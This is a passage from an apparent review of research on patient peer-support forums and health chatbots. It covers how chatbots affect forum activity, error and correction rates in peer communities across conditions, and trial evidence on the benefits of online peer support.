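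Disease-specific forums have had no comparable test. Ning and colleagues (2025) analysed over 110,000 threads from House086, a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, in *Online Health-Seeking Behaviors and Information Needs Among Patients With Lymphoma in China*. The number of people starting threads dipped in 2020–21 and returned to a peak level by 2023. They attribute the slower growth after 2020 partly to patient groups on the messaging app WeChat, so a forum can lose members to other peer groups as well as to chatbots. Their data end before chatbots became a common topic on the forum.

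Post counts also leave out people who only read. If someone used to find old threads through a search engine and now asks a chatbot, the number of new posts doesn't change. Steady posting therefore suggests that few chatbot questions replaced a forum post, but chatbots could still have replaced a lot of forum reading. Data on visits to patient forums, like the data Burtch and colleagues had for Stack Overflow, would help settle this.

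### What patients bring back from chatbots

Some people use both chatbots and peer communities. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of online knowledge communities. Participants turned to AI for convenience but still took complex, ambiguous or trust-sensitive questions to other people. The team recruited partly through Reddit and Zhihu, a similar Chinese site, so the sample probably under-represents people who had given up on such communities.

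The closest look at how people use chatbots alongside peer communities for health is *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (Feng He, 2026), a study of House086, a forum with more than 166,000 registered members. Feng He searched the forum for mentions of AI and found 409 candidate threads. Feng He then removed irrelevant threads, as well as 45 from one promotional account and 14 from before ChatGPT's release, which left 337. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each thread into a structured record, which Feng He checked against the original. No second person coded the threads, so the inter-rater agreement is unknown.

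AI came up in forum threads about 1.6 times a month in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and more than 17 times a month after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek arrived in early 2025. Patients introduced AI in 55.5% of these threads, carers in 35.0%, and administrators and other forum authorities in 9.5%. Most had used it for information (83.1%), and 22.6% had used it to check a doctor's advice or a care decision. Their experiences were mostly favourable, but in 16.9% of the threads AI had left the person overwhelmed. Before any diagnosis was confirmed, one carer showed a chatbot a parent's scan report and read that survival was unlikely.

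Other members responded at least partly to what the poster wanted in 81.6% of threads, but said nothing about the AI in 73.3%, including some threads with no replies. Among threads where someone took up the poster's request, 68% still had no comment on the AI. In 76 threads, the poster asked members to judge between conflicting sources, nearly always including a chatbot's answer, and nobody addressed the AI in 71.1% of these.

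Members could be very useful when they did engage. One carer had read in a chatbot's answer that the national insurance scheme now covered an expensive lymphoma drug. One member couldn't find the news online, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price. In another thread, a chatbot recommended a treatment that the patient's doctor had advised against. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms and that only one carried a specific risk for people with weak immune systems. Clinicians elsewhere later acted in line with the chatbot's advice.

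But members could also be wrong about the chatbot. One patient was frightened when an AI read a blood result as dangerously low. A member suggested that the AI had misread the report, which calmed the patient. When Feng He looked at the uploaded image, the value was abnormal, so the chatbot had apparently read it correctly.

These threads can't show how often patients bring a chatbot's answer to their peers, because patients who were satisfied with the answer had no reason to post. Some questions would never have been posted even without chatbots. One member, for example, used AI to monitor bowel movements from photographs too embarrassing to send to a doctor.

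### A mental health community that added AI replies

A community can also add a chatbot itself. In *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026) studied a Chinese platform where patients post in free public forums and licensed counsellors reply, partly to attract paying clients. In February 2023 the platform added an AI agent that replied automatically to posts in one subforum, *Thoughts*, but not in the neighbouring subforum, *Answers*. The agent was soon writing nearly 100 times as many replies a week as the average counsellor.

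The estimates imply that, compared with the same weeks of 2022, posts roughly doubled in *Thoughts*, where the agent replied, and fell by nearly two-thirds in *Answers*. The two subforums were of similar size on average, so much of the apparent growth in *Thoughts* may have come from patients switching from *Answers* to get a faster reply.

Counsellors' replies in *Thoughts* rose slightly overall, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. Those who had paying clients and hadn't previously posted in public replied more, presumably to stay visible. Those who had replied in public without earning anything from consultations replied less. Likes per reply fell in every group. Zhang and colleagues think the many AI replies reduced the recognition that had motivated the unpaid group.

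The study covers professional counsellors rather than peers, but the unpaid ones are the nearest equivalent to volunteers who answer questions on patient forums. If those volunteers react the same way, adding AI replies could bring in more questions and drive away some of the people who answer them. However, the unpaid group had only 42 counsellors, and the analysis didn't include patients' replies to one another.

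### Comparing peers alone with peers plus a chatbot

Rating chatbots and forums separately can't show what happens when forum members also use a chatbot, because the result depends on what people do when the two disagree.

Take the invented rates from earlier, with harmful advice 12% of the time from a forum and 5% of the time from a chatbot, and assume that their errors are unrelated. Both will give harmful advice on 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6% of questions. Exactly one will on 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 15.8%. If p is the share of those disagreements in which the person follows the harmful advice, then:

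harm rate with both = 0.6% + p × 15.8%

Someone who always spots the bad advice lowers the rate to 0.6%, while someone who always falls for it ends up at 16.4%, which is worse than using either source alone. Adding the chatbot helps a forum user if p, the chance of falling for the bad advice, is below about 72%, but adding the forum helps a chatbot user only if p is below about 28%. Between those thresholds, using both sources is better than using the forum alone but worse than using the chatbot alone.

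The errors are probably related. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, developers trained chatbots largely on text from public websites, including Reddit. A chatbot may therefore repeat a forum's mistake, and a patient who finds the same false claim in both places may take it as confirmation. The House086 threads suggest that patients often have to settle a disagreement without anyone else discussing the chatbot's answer.

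A trial could measure the combined effect by randomly assigning some members of an arthritis forum to use a chatbot as well. But they would bring its answers back into threads that the comparison group reads. Assigning whole forums instead of individual members would avoid most of this. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem because the AI had also affected the neighbouring subforum, so they used a separate platform as one of their comparisons.

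If chatbots do empty the forums, the baseline will change over time as good members leave and the mix of questions shifts. Xue and colleagues found that simpler questions were more likely to disappear from Stack Overflow. If the same happened on a patient forum, the remaining questions would be harder, and members would get more of them wrong without having become less knowledgeable. A chatbot tested on easier questions would then seem to have become more accurate than the members. Researchers can avoid this by giving both sources the same questions.

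A forum can also lose the people who answer questions. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) reports that, in a group of ordinary Stack Overflow users, 4,506 of the 7,308 who had answered questions before ChatGPT gave no answers in the period studied afterwards, and only 611 new answerers joined. People also leave forums for other reasons, so ChatGPT does not account for the whole loss. A patient forum that lost answerers at that rate would have fewer people to correct a bad reply, even if the number of questions stayed the same.

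AI may also write some of the answers on forums. On House086, members posted AI-written summaries of drug research without traceable sources. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts on Reddit had risen only two to three percentage points more in information communities than in hobby groups. They found no extra rise in comments, but their detectors couldn't reliably recognise comments written by some newer models. A researcher who collects "peer" answers today may therefore be comparing a chatbot partly with other chatbots, which would make the two sources look more alike than they are.

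## How often peer communities are wrong and how they correct errors

The net-effect formula requires a rate of harmful advice for peer communities, and the invented examples used 12%. Researchers who reviewed real posts report error rates from 0.2% to 55%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as an error and which posts they included.

### A review with few studies to draw on

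Treadgold searched for studies up to November 2023 and found 3,136 records. Only 14 met the criteria, of which ten were primary studies and four were earlier reviews. These articles reported poor or mixed information more often than good, but the results varied widely by condition. Information about heart failure and sickle cell disease was poor, while information about HIV, endometriosis and glaucoma was fairly good. For COVID-19, posts about symptoms were mostly sound, but posts about the vaccines included false claims about infertility and altered DNA.

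The number of articles with negative findings doesn't measure how many posts are wrong. Five of the 14 articles looked only for misinformation and didn't count good answers. The 14 also don't include a 2006 study of a breast cancer mailing list that found very few errors, even though the search had no start date.

Treadgold reports that concerns are most serious for life-threatening long-term conditions such as cancer and diabetes, but that finding comes from two reviews of social media in general. In one of them, *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (2021), Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez gathered 69 studies, more than half of them about vaccines, drugs or smoking. They counted claims based on anecdotal evidence as misinformation, so "the nausea stopped when I took it at bedtime" might qualify even if it is true and useful. The only primary study of diabetes threads in Treadgold's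 review found few inaccuracies.

### Error rates by condition

*An analysis of the diagnostic accuracy and peer-to-peer health information* (Farnood, Johnston and Mair, 2021) collected 639 replies about heart failure posted between 2016 and 2019 on ten public forums in the UK and the US. It graded the 298 replies that dealt with diagnosis against British clinical guidelines, or against the British Heart Foundation's website where the guidelines didn't cover the point.

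About 11% of those replies agreed at least partly with these standards. Another 10% conflicted with them and could have been harmful. A further 23% had no evidence behind them but didn't look dangerous, and 10% drew on personal experience. The largest group, 46%, told the person to see a professional or pointed to another source of information.

Treadgold describes most of the information on these forums as low quality. That seems harsh, because nearly half the replies made no medical claim and referred the poster to a doctor or a website. But excluding those replies raises the potentially harmful share from 10% of all replies to 18% of the rest.

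The highest error rate comes from two Facebook groups about sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In *Accuracy of online medical information* (2023), Slick and colleagues coded a month of threads from the groups. Of the 487 posts, 311 were social and 173 were medical. Inaccurate information appeared in 55.1% of the medical posts, or about a fifth of all posts. (The abstract also puts the inaccurate share at less than half, which contradicts its own figures.) According to Treadgold, specialists judged the posts against clinical guidelines and found errors about pain, natural supplements and hydroxyurea, a standard drug for the disease.

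Treadgold also covers a 2021 study of Facebook posts about endometriosis, a condition in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Towne and colleagues, who ran the study, checked posts against guidelines and journal articles and found little misinformation, but Treadgold gives no percentage.

There is no error rate for glaucoma communities either. In *Social media use by patients with glaucoma* (McGregor, Somner and colleagues, 2014), two coders sorted 3,785 items from five platforms by theme. Sites without moderators contained more misleading information. Posts also presented complementary therapies and poorly supported treatments more positively than established ones, which could mislead a reader even if each post honestly described someone's experience.

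In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) assessed whole threads instead of single posts. They picked 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient, choosing questions that the poster could, and probably should, have taken to a doctor. Eight doctors and nine laypeople scored the threads from 1 (best) to 5 on accuracy and completeness. They also scored how sensible and useful the replies were, and whether a reader would act appropriately after reading them.

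Assessors rated the information as somewhat or very inaccurate in 11 of the 79 assessments (14%) and as badly incomplete in 18 (23%). In just three (4%), they concluded that someone might put their health at risk. Eight of the ten lowest-rated threads were about chickenpox, usually the mildest of the three illnesses, partly because people argued about vaccination and herbal remedies.

The lowest error rate comes from the Breast Cancer Mailing List, an unmoderated email list with about 500 participants. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information*, reviewed 4,600 messages from January to April 2005. A general practitioner flagged 32 statements, which an internist and a breast cancer surgeon checked against the research literature. All three agreed that ten were false or misleading, a rate of 0.22% of messages. The true rate was probably higher,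 because the other two clinicians checked only what the general practitioner had flagged. The team also excluded questions and statements phrased as opinions, so "I believe turmeric works better than methotrexate" wouldn't count as an error.

*What I've Learned from E-Patients* (Hoch and Ferguson, 2005) used a looser standard and reported a higher figure, about 6% of posts, for an epilepsy group run by volunteer patient moderators. The figure includes any post that some of the medical reviewers considered at least partly mistaken, misinterpreted, outdated or incomplete.

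More recent studies have found higher rates. In *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* (Høj, Thomsen and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers classified 7,515 comments (kappa 0.89) from a group for people with asthma, hay fever and eczema, and found 12% misleading. In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, 2023), two psychologists found misinformation in 26.1% of 1,534 statements from two Italian Facebook groups for mental health.

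Gunawardene (2025), in *Characteristics and Medical Accuracy of Online Discussions of Retinal Conditions*, found that 31 of 76 factual statements (40.8%) on two Reddit forums about eyes were inaccurate. These forums are a poor match for a patient group, since people who identified themselves as optometrists or ophthalmologists wrote about a fifth of the comments. They don't seem to have been more accurate than everyone else. Health professionals got 8 of 22 statements wrong and other people got 20 of 54 wrong, or about 37% in each case. (Those errors add up to 28, three short of the total.)

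| Study | Condition and source | Judges | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | Breast cancer, email list | Three clinicians | 4,600 messages | 0.22% false or misleading |
| Hoch and Ferguson | Epilepsy, online group | Medical reviewers | Posts | About 6% at least partly mistaken, outdated or incomplete |
| Farnood and colleagues | Heart failure, ten forums | Nursing and medical researchers | 298 replies about diagnosis | 10% potentially harmful |
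| Høj and colleagues | Asthma and allergies, Facebook | Two of the researchers | 7,515 comments | 12% misleading |
| Cole and colleagues | HIV, diabetes and chickenpox, three sites | Eight doctors, nine laypeople | 79 assessments of 25 threads | 14% inaccurate, 4% a risk to health |
| Bizzotto | Mental health, two Facebook groups | Two psychologists | 1,534 statements | 26.1% contained misinformation |
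| Gunawardene | Retinal conditions, two Reddit forums | Two retina specialists | 76 factual statements | 40.8% inaccurate |
| Slick and colleagues | Sickle cell disease, two Facebook groups | Specialists | 173 medical posts | 55.1% included inaccuracies |
| McGregor and colleagues | Glaucoma, five platforms | Two coders | 3,785 items | No error rate |
| Towne and colleagues | Endometriosis, Facebook | Researchers | Posts | "Little misinformation", according to Treadgold |

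### Why the rates can't be averaged

Many posts make no factual claim, so the error rate depends heavily on whether researchers include them. In the Danish group, 11% of comments were useful, 12% were misleading, and the other 77% were neither, because they offered sympathy, experiences or little of substance. Høj and colleagues report that comments encouraging people to change their behaviour made up 23% of the total, and that 52% of these were misleading. The useful and misleading comments also add up to 23%, and 12 is 52% of 23. The 12% and 52% figures therefore seem to describe the same misleading comments, first as a share of all comments and then as a share of those with some medical content.

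The error rate also depends on whether assessments or threads are counted, and on how many assessors must agree. In the ratings from Cole and colleagues, assessors judged a thread inaccurate in 14% of assessments. Six of the 25 threads (24%) were judged inaccurate by at least one assessor, but only one (4%) by most of the assessors.

Raters also disagree about the same threads. One thread was about whether a five-month-old was too young to be exposed to chickenpox on purpose. Total scores run from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), and one doctor gave the thread 10 while another gave it 23. No thread got the worst overall band from everyone who rated it.

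Much of the Italian result comes from the study's broad definition of misinformation. More than half of the statements that the psychologists flagged were what Bizzotto calls context misinformation, where the speaker lacks the knowledge or standing to draw a conclusion. For example, a member might suggest that another member's symptoms could be an anxiety disorder, which may well be true. Only 118 statements, or 8% of the total, were false for lack of scientific evidence, the category closest to misinformation as defined earlier. Another 53 were requests for help that started from a wrong assumption.

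Strict marking also makes long posts more likely to fail. Gunawardene counted a partly inaccurate statement as inaccurate, and Høj and colleagues called a comment misleading if it contained one wrong or unproven detail. If each detail has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a post with ten details has a 40% chance of failing. Chatbot answers tend to be much longer than forum replies, so a fair comparison has to allow for length.

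Researchers often study topics already known for misinformation, and the rates differ a lot between topics. In the review by Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, they were about 30% for medical treatments and 43% for vaccines, and reached 87% in some studies of smoking products and drugs. Nobody seems to have randomly sampled health questions from patient groups in general, so there is no overall average to report.

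The figures for harmful advice are the most relevant to the net-effect formula, because someone can be wrong about how a drug works without hurting anyone. These figures are 10% of diagnostic replies on the heart failure forums and 4% of thread assessments from Cole and colleagues. They suggest that the invented 12% was a little high, but both are based on raters' judgments of what might happen, and the second covers only 25 threads.

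### Scoring tools made for leaflets and websites

Five of the 14 articles in Treadgold's review scored quality with a specific tool, and one of the five used a tool its own researchers had developed. The best known of the published tools is DISCERN, a list of 16 questions about written information on treatment choices. Raters judge whether the text has clear aims, gives its sources and their dates, is balanced and mentions uncertainty. They also judge whether it describes how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what would happen without treatment and how the choices affect quality of life. For the last question, they give the text an overall rating.

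The Health on the Net Code of Conduct (HONcode) has eight principles for health websites, covering matters such as the authors' authority, confidentiality, sources, sponsorship and honest advertising. The benchmark from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) is the shortest, with four standards. Readers should be able to see who wrote the page (authorship), where the facts come from (attribution), who owns or pays for the site (disclosure) and how recent the page is (currency).

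None of these tools directly measures whether the claims are true. A turmeric shop's page could meet all four JAMA standards if it named its author and owner, listed references and gave a recent date. The forum member's reply recommending methotrexate at bedtime would probably meet only the standard on dates. It would also lose points on DISCERN for omitting the risks of the alternatives, which is unreasonable to expect in a two-line reply.

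An older study tested whether features like these help people spot errors. Elmer Bernstam, who also worked on the mailing-list study, led a team that scored 343 web pages about breast cancer on 15 quality criteria, including the authors' credentials and whether the page listed references. Eighteen pages (5.2%) contained a total of 41 inaccurate statements, according to Medical Xpress (2008). The criteria didn't help identify those pages, as HealthDay's *Online Breast Cancer Info Fairly Accurate* also reports.

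Treadgold found no tool designed for peer groups, and the existing ones suit a finished document with a known author and a publisher who answers for it. A thread has many authors, usually under made-up names, and it keeps changing. A scorer has to decide whether to mark each reply separately or the whole discussion, including any corrections. Treadgold suggests that researchers could still use the existing tools as a guide, but also cites academics who argue that these tools are better for judging a site's formality or design than its substance. The academics' view is more convincing, since a peer group could fail on every formal point and still give good advice.

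Cole and colleagues wrote their own criteria, which are more useful for comparing communities with chatbots. They asked raters to consider what a person would do after reading the whole thread. A better tool would also record whether a member presented a claim as fact or as personal experience, and whether anyone corrected it in time.

### How members correct a false claim

When the man on the arthritis forum who gave up methotrexate for turmeric tells everyone to do the same, the error stands unless someone who knows better sees his post and replies. On the breast cancer list, members corrected seven of the ten false or misleading statements. With so few errors, though, the true share that members correct could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

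Six members corrected the seven statements, and three of the six had posted false statements themselves. One of them wrote three of the corrections, all about drug expiry. The members who made or corrected errors ranked on average in the top 1.6% of the list by total messages sent. Losing even a few such active members could therefore leave many errors uncorrected.

A correction also has to persuade people. *You get to know the people* describes research which found that forum readers gave more weight to how similar a writer seemed to them, in experience, background and views, than to how credible the information was. The woman whose joints got worse on turmeric may therefore be more convincing than a pharmacist with a list of references. But the man who recommended turmeric could also be convincing, if readers see themselves in him.

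Votes can help sort good replies from bad, but they reflect what readers like, and a confidently stated error can be popular. About four in ten of the factual statements checked in Gunawardene's sample were wrong, even though the sample consisted of the top posts and the top three comments under each. Without a sample of low-ranked comments, we can't tell whether voting had improved accuracy. Facebook orders its feed partly by each post's likes, comments and shares, so a member who argues beneath a false post may help more people see it.

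Moderators can also correct errors, but the breast cancer list had no moderator and still had the lowest error rate in the table. A group may therefore be able to manage without one if enough well-informed members are active.

Corrections on the list appeared after four and a half hours on average, and always within about nine. That is quick for volunteers, but some people will already have read the original claim. The list emailed every message to every subscriber, so corrections reached the same people as the errors. On a forum, someone who reads the turmeric reply in the evening and doesn't come back will miss a correction posted at midnight, though people who later find the thread through a search engine will see both.

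The effect of delay is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of false claims that somebody corrects, e the share of readers who see a claim before its correction appears, and b the share of those early readers who come back and see the correction. If every claim has the same number of readers, then:

share of readers who see no correction = (1 − c) + c × e × (1 − b)

With the breast cancer list's c of 0.7, and invented values of 0.4 for e and 0.5 for b, 44% of readers would see no correction. Instant corrections would lower this only to 30%, because members never correct the other 30% of errors. In a group where members correct one error in six, 87% of readers would see no correction, and instant corrections would lower that to 83%. When a group leaves most errors uncorrected, correcting more of them matters more than correcting them faster.

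Correction worked in two of the threads from Cole and colleagues. In one, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots on Reddit and asked whether they were chickenpox. Four of the seven assessors thought the replies inaccurate, but some replies recommended seeing a doctor, and the parent later reported doing so. In the other, about the five-month-old, parents disagreed about the danger, and the mother concluded from their replies that the best age to catch chickenpox was between two and six. These cases are encouraging, but people who followed bad advice may be less likely to report back.

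Members can easily overlook missing information. When someone with HIV asked Reddit how others coped with depression, one doctor gave the thread the lowest score for completeness because no reply had suggested professional help. The thread had no false statement to correct, so a member would have had to notice that the most important advice was missing.

### Peer-led and expert-led groups

Bizzotto's team studied two Italian Facebook groups, one run by ordinary members, with about 5,500 members, and one led by experts, with about 12,000. The team sampled two threads a month from each group from 2019 to 2021, for a total of 144. Of these, 31 contained no misinformation, 29 contained misinformation that somebody corrected, and 84 (58%) contained misinformation that nobody corrected.

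| | Peer-led group | Expert-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Statements containing misinformation | 224 of 692 (32%) | 177 of 842 (21%) |
| Threads with misinformation that someone corrected | 10 of 60 (17%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Corrected when the opening post was wrong | 9 of 28 (32%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Corrected when only the comments were wrong | 1 of 32 (3%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it, and it is large. Members were fairly willing to correct a newcomer whose question rested on a mistake, but they rarely challenged an error in somebody's answer. Bizzotto suggests that people notice a mistake more easily in the opening post. Politeness may also play a part, because it is awkward to contradict someone who is trying to help. People who ask for advice need protection from wrong answers, and the peer-led group did worst at correcting those.

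About a quarter of moderators' statements contained misinformation (15 of 61), almost the same share as for members. Moderators corrected others more often, in 18% of their statements, compared with 5% for members. But members still wrote 72 of the 83 corrections because they far outnumbered moderators.

The comparison between the groups is weaker than the percentages suggest. The study had only one group of each kind, so any difference in their members, size or habits could be mistaken for an effect of expert leadership. The coders also read only the opening posts and the first level of comments. Facebook users often challenge a comment by replying directly beneath it, and the coders would have missed those corrections. The true correction rates may be a good deal higher, particularly for errors in comments.

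The study is more informative about where errors occur. Misinformation appeared in 57% of replies that gave facts and 45% of those that explained how to do something, but in only 9% of replies that offered emotional support. None of the replies that told people to see a professional contained any. Among statements about treatment, 46% of those that mentioned stopping it contained misinformation, compared with 29% of the rest. The figure was 60% for those that mentioned alternative medicine. The woman who wants to skip a week of methotrexate is asking the sort of question these groups answered badly.

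### Groups that repeat an error

Self-correction depends on enough members knowing the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people reply to a question and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will then be right 84% of the time, which is better than asking one person. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. If all five got their opinion from the same video, their replies together are no more reliable than one person's. More replies can therefore correct a mistake or reinforce it, depending on how many members share it.

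On some topics, well-informed members seem to prevail. *You get to know the people* cites a study of a diabetes forum where researchers found no inaccurate information and members soon countered a controversial opinion. Hoch and Ferguson often saw members of the epilepsy group challenge doubtful claims. Those members also seemed to overestimate how much of the group's information was wrong, which probably made them careful readers. Hoch is a neurologist who worked with the founder of the group's website and became an enthusiast for such groups, so these observations need independent support.

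Cannabis for glaucoma shows the opposite. *Marijuana, Glaucoma, and Social Media* (Shaw, 2021) summarizes a study by Jia and colleagues of the nine leading patient-run glaucoma groups on Facebook and the top results on Google and YouTube. Support for cannabis was strong across the groups and search results, although the American Glaucoma Society and the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommend against it. A patient who doubted one group and checked another, or searched the web, would probably have found the same advice.

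In what researchers call an echo chamber, like-minded people repeat a claim to one another and few challenge it. Treadgold describes false claims about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine that clustered in particular Reddit communities, although the amount on Reddit as a whole fell over time. People who promote eating disorders use coded language to find one another, so outsiders may never see the posts that most need an answer. Members who disagree can also leave, which makes the remaining group look more unanimous. For example, someone who stopped taking turmeric because it didn't work has little reason to stay in a group devoted to it.

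There is some evidence that these errors affect treatment. In *Online peer support in rheumatology*, clinicians described patients who had disregarded medical advice because of misinformation from support groups. One rheumatologist complained of exaggerated fears that hydroxychloroquine, another drug for arthritis, damages people's sight. Patients' complaints included people who sold cures to the desperate and self-appointed experts who gave advice without being qualified. The frequency and tone of such claims varied with the platform, the moderation and the culture of the group. The clinicians' accounts show that harm can happen but not how often. Doctors see patients who stopped their tablets on a stranger's advice, but they may never hear about patients whose forum persuaded them to keep taking them.

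## What peer communities do for their members

In interviews and surveys, members of peer communities describe many benefits besides accurate information, but researchers have found much less evidence of these benefits in randomised trials.

### Benefits that members describe

*A mixed studies systematic review on the health and wellbeing effects* (Mills, Drury and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 studies of online support groups for chronic physical conditions, 39 of them about cancer. Most of the 100 were surveys or interviews. Feeling less alone was one of the most consistent benefits, appearing in 12 qualitative studies and reported by between 76% and 100% of participants in surveys.

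Some of the relief came from being believed. In three studies, two of them about Long Covid, members reassured one another that they weren't "crazy" and that their symptoms weren't psychosomatic. People with diabetes felt normal again partly because they could share gallows humour with others who had the disease.

Members also pick up practical know-how, much of it too minor for a clinic appointment, such as where to keep an inhaler. One member of an endometriosis group said the group's suggestions helped her stay ahead of pain that would once have sent her to hospital. This advice often comes with a personal story. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) found more personal narrative in replies from Alzheimer's carers than in those from chatbots.

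Treadgold cites research in which groups helped people navigate health services. Focus group members in *Peer-Generated Health Information* used other patients' posts as a starting point for their own reading and for conversations with their doctors, then made treatment decisions with those doctors. That is reassuring, although people who had stopped seeing doctors may have been less likely to join a focus group.

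Groups can also notice things that clinicians miss. Treadgold mentions cases where members' conversations identified health problems that professionals hadn't yet considered, and others where shared experiences led to campaigns for better care. A doctor may reasonably put one patient's odd side effect down to chance, but somebody is more likely to investigate if forty people describe it in a single thread.

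### What the trials found

*Health related virtual communities and electronic support groups* (Eysenbach, Powell and colleagues, 2004) seems to be the first systematic review of the controlled evidence. It covers 38 studies, including 20 randomised trials. In 31 of the 38, the peer group came with something else, such as a course or contact with a health professional, so nobody could tell which part had worked. Six studied peer groups mostly on their own, but none was randomised, and health professionals helped to run the groups in five. Three of the 12 studies that measured depression found a significant improvement, as did five of the 12 that measured social support.

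One randomised trial in the review did test peer support separately from the website it came with. It gave people who wanted to stop smoking either a full or a minimal website, with or without a peer group. Among those with the minimal website, 9.3% of people offered the group had stopped smoking at six months, compared with 7.6% of those not offered it. With the full website, the figures were 10% and 10.8%. Fewer than one in ten people used what the trial offered them, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

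*Effect of Internet peer-support groups on psychosocial adjustment to cancer* (Høybye, Dalton and colleagues, 2010) reports the biggest trial for cancer, which was run in Denmark. The researchers randomly assigned 58 week-long rehabilitation courses, attended by 921 cancer survivors, and analysed results for 794 people. On 27 of the courses, participants also heard a lecture about using the internet and could join an online group with others from their course. Six months later, those offered online groups had improved less than the control group on measures of depression, helplessness, confusion and anxious preoccupation. By 12 months those differences had gone, and the people offered online groups reported more vigour than the control group. The researchers tested many scales at three dates, so some of these results may be due to chance. Overall mood and self-rated health didn't differ between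 the groups at any point.

Smaller cancer trials have had mixed results. *Fighting spirit expressed by women with breast cancer* describes Bosom Buddies, a 12-week online group for 72 women, in which a health professional moderated the discussion and set a topic each week. Members had less depression, trauma and stress than women on a waiting list, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 0.54 (small to moderate). Mills and colleagues include a trial with 68 immigrants with cancer, in which weekly online groups did no better than usual care on depression, pain or quality of life. In another trial, 125 women with breast cancer received self-help materials, and some also joined weekly moderated chats. The chats reduced loneliness but not depression or anxiety.

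In the review's least favourable cancer result, women assigned to an unmoderated email group had poorer wellbeing after four months and after a year than women assigned to an educational website.

A wider review from 2024, *A systematic review of peer support interventions to improve psychosocial functioning*, found no effect on anxiety in four of seven studies of cancer survivors, and no change in distress in three of six. One-to-one support may work better. *How effective is peer-to-peer support in cancer patients and survivors?* (2023) includes a trial in which 52 newly diagnosed women had weekly contact for up to six months with a trained peer counsellor who had finished treatment for breast cancer. Their quality of life improved more over a year than that of 52 women without a counsellor. However, weekly contact with a trained counsellor is very different from talking to strangers on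 a forum.

The trial closest to the case of the woman with methotrexate nausea gave people with arthritis online education, either alone or with a private Facebook group. Mills and colleagues reported that adding the group made no difference to symptoms, pain, depression, anxiety, quality of life or how people managed their disease.

Trials for depression have also had mixed results. Griffiths, Mackinnon and colleagues (2012), in *The Effectiveness of an Online Support Group for Members of the Community*, randomly assigned distressed adults to a support group, an automated therapy-training programme, both, or a control website for 12 weeks. People in the support group generally had better outcomes at six and twelve months, but not at three, according to *Direction to an Internet Support Group Compared With Online Expressive Writing* (Dean, Potts and Barker, 2016).

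Griffiths and colleagues had built their group for the trial, whereas Dean and colleagues tested referring people to an existing forum, as a GP might. Their 863 participants either joined Psych Central, a busy mental health site, or wrote privately about an upsetting experience for at least five minutes a fortnight. Both groups improved by similar amounts over six months. On a depression scale where higher scores are worse, the forum group's average fell from 28.3 to 21.8 and the writing group's from 30.2 to 21.5.

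Only 24% of participants completed the final questionnaire, so this is weak evidence that the two were equally good. Within the forum group, the 57 people who used the forum more than twice improved by 6.7 points, and the 46 who barely used it improved by 6.1. Most of the improvement therefore probably had little to do with the forum.

*Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), a new meta-analysis, has the most encouraging results. It covers 29 controlled studies with 5,825 participants and pools the results of 26 of those studies. It gives the results as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Negative numbers favour peer support for depression and anxiety, and positive numbers favour it for all other outcomes.

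| Outcome | Studies | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 22 | −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.14 |
| Anxiety | 10 | −0.47 | −0.68 to −0.27 |
| Social functioning | 16 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |
| Quality of life | 7 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Personal recovery | 9 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| Taking an active part in one's care | 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Confidence in managing | 7 | 0.30 | −0.05 to 0.65 |
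| Engagement with treatment | 6 | 1.75 | −1.95 to 5.44 |
| Satisfaction with services | 5 | 0.13 | −0.16 to 0.43 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.28 means that the average person with peer support was less depressed than about 61% of the control group. On the scale that Dean and colleagues used, the difference would be about three and a half points. This benefit is modest, but many patients would welcome it.

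It is less clear that an open forum provides the same benefit. Professionals helped to deliver about half of the programmes that Croke and colleagues included, and the others offered support from trained peer counsellors. About a quarter of the programmes added phone calls or in-person meetings. Peers working alone did at least as well as those working with professionals, which suggests that the professionals weren't essential, though training and a fixed programme may have been.

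There is much less evidence for diabetes and for carers. Eysenbach and colleagues found four diabetes studies that measured long-term blood sugar, and the only one that showed a significant improvement had no control group. Mills and colleagues cite an analysis of health records in which members of a closed Facebook group had lower blood sugar than other patients, but people who join such groups may already take more care of themselves. *A mixed methods cross-sectional study of peer support needs and barriers*, a 2026 survey of people in Ireland who care for someone with multiple sclerosis, found no significant link between using online peer support and loneliness, wellbeing or social support, but the survey was small and could easily have missed one.

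### Why surveys and trials disagree

In one survey that Mills and colleagues reviewed, 94.7% of women in a private email group said it had made a positive difference to their quality of life. But in four controlled studies in the same review, quality of life improved no more for people in online groups than for those in comparison groups.

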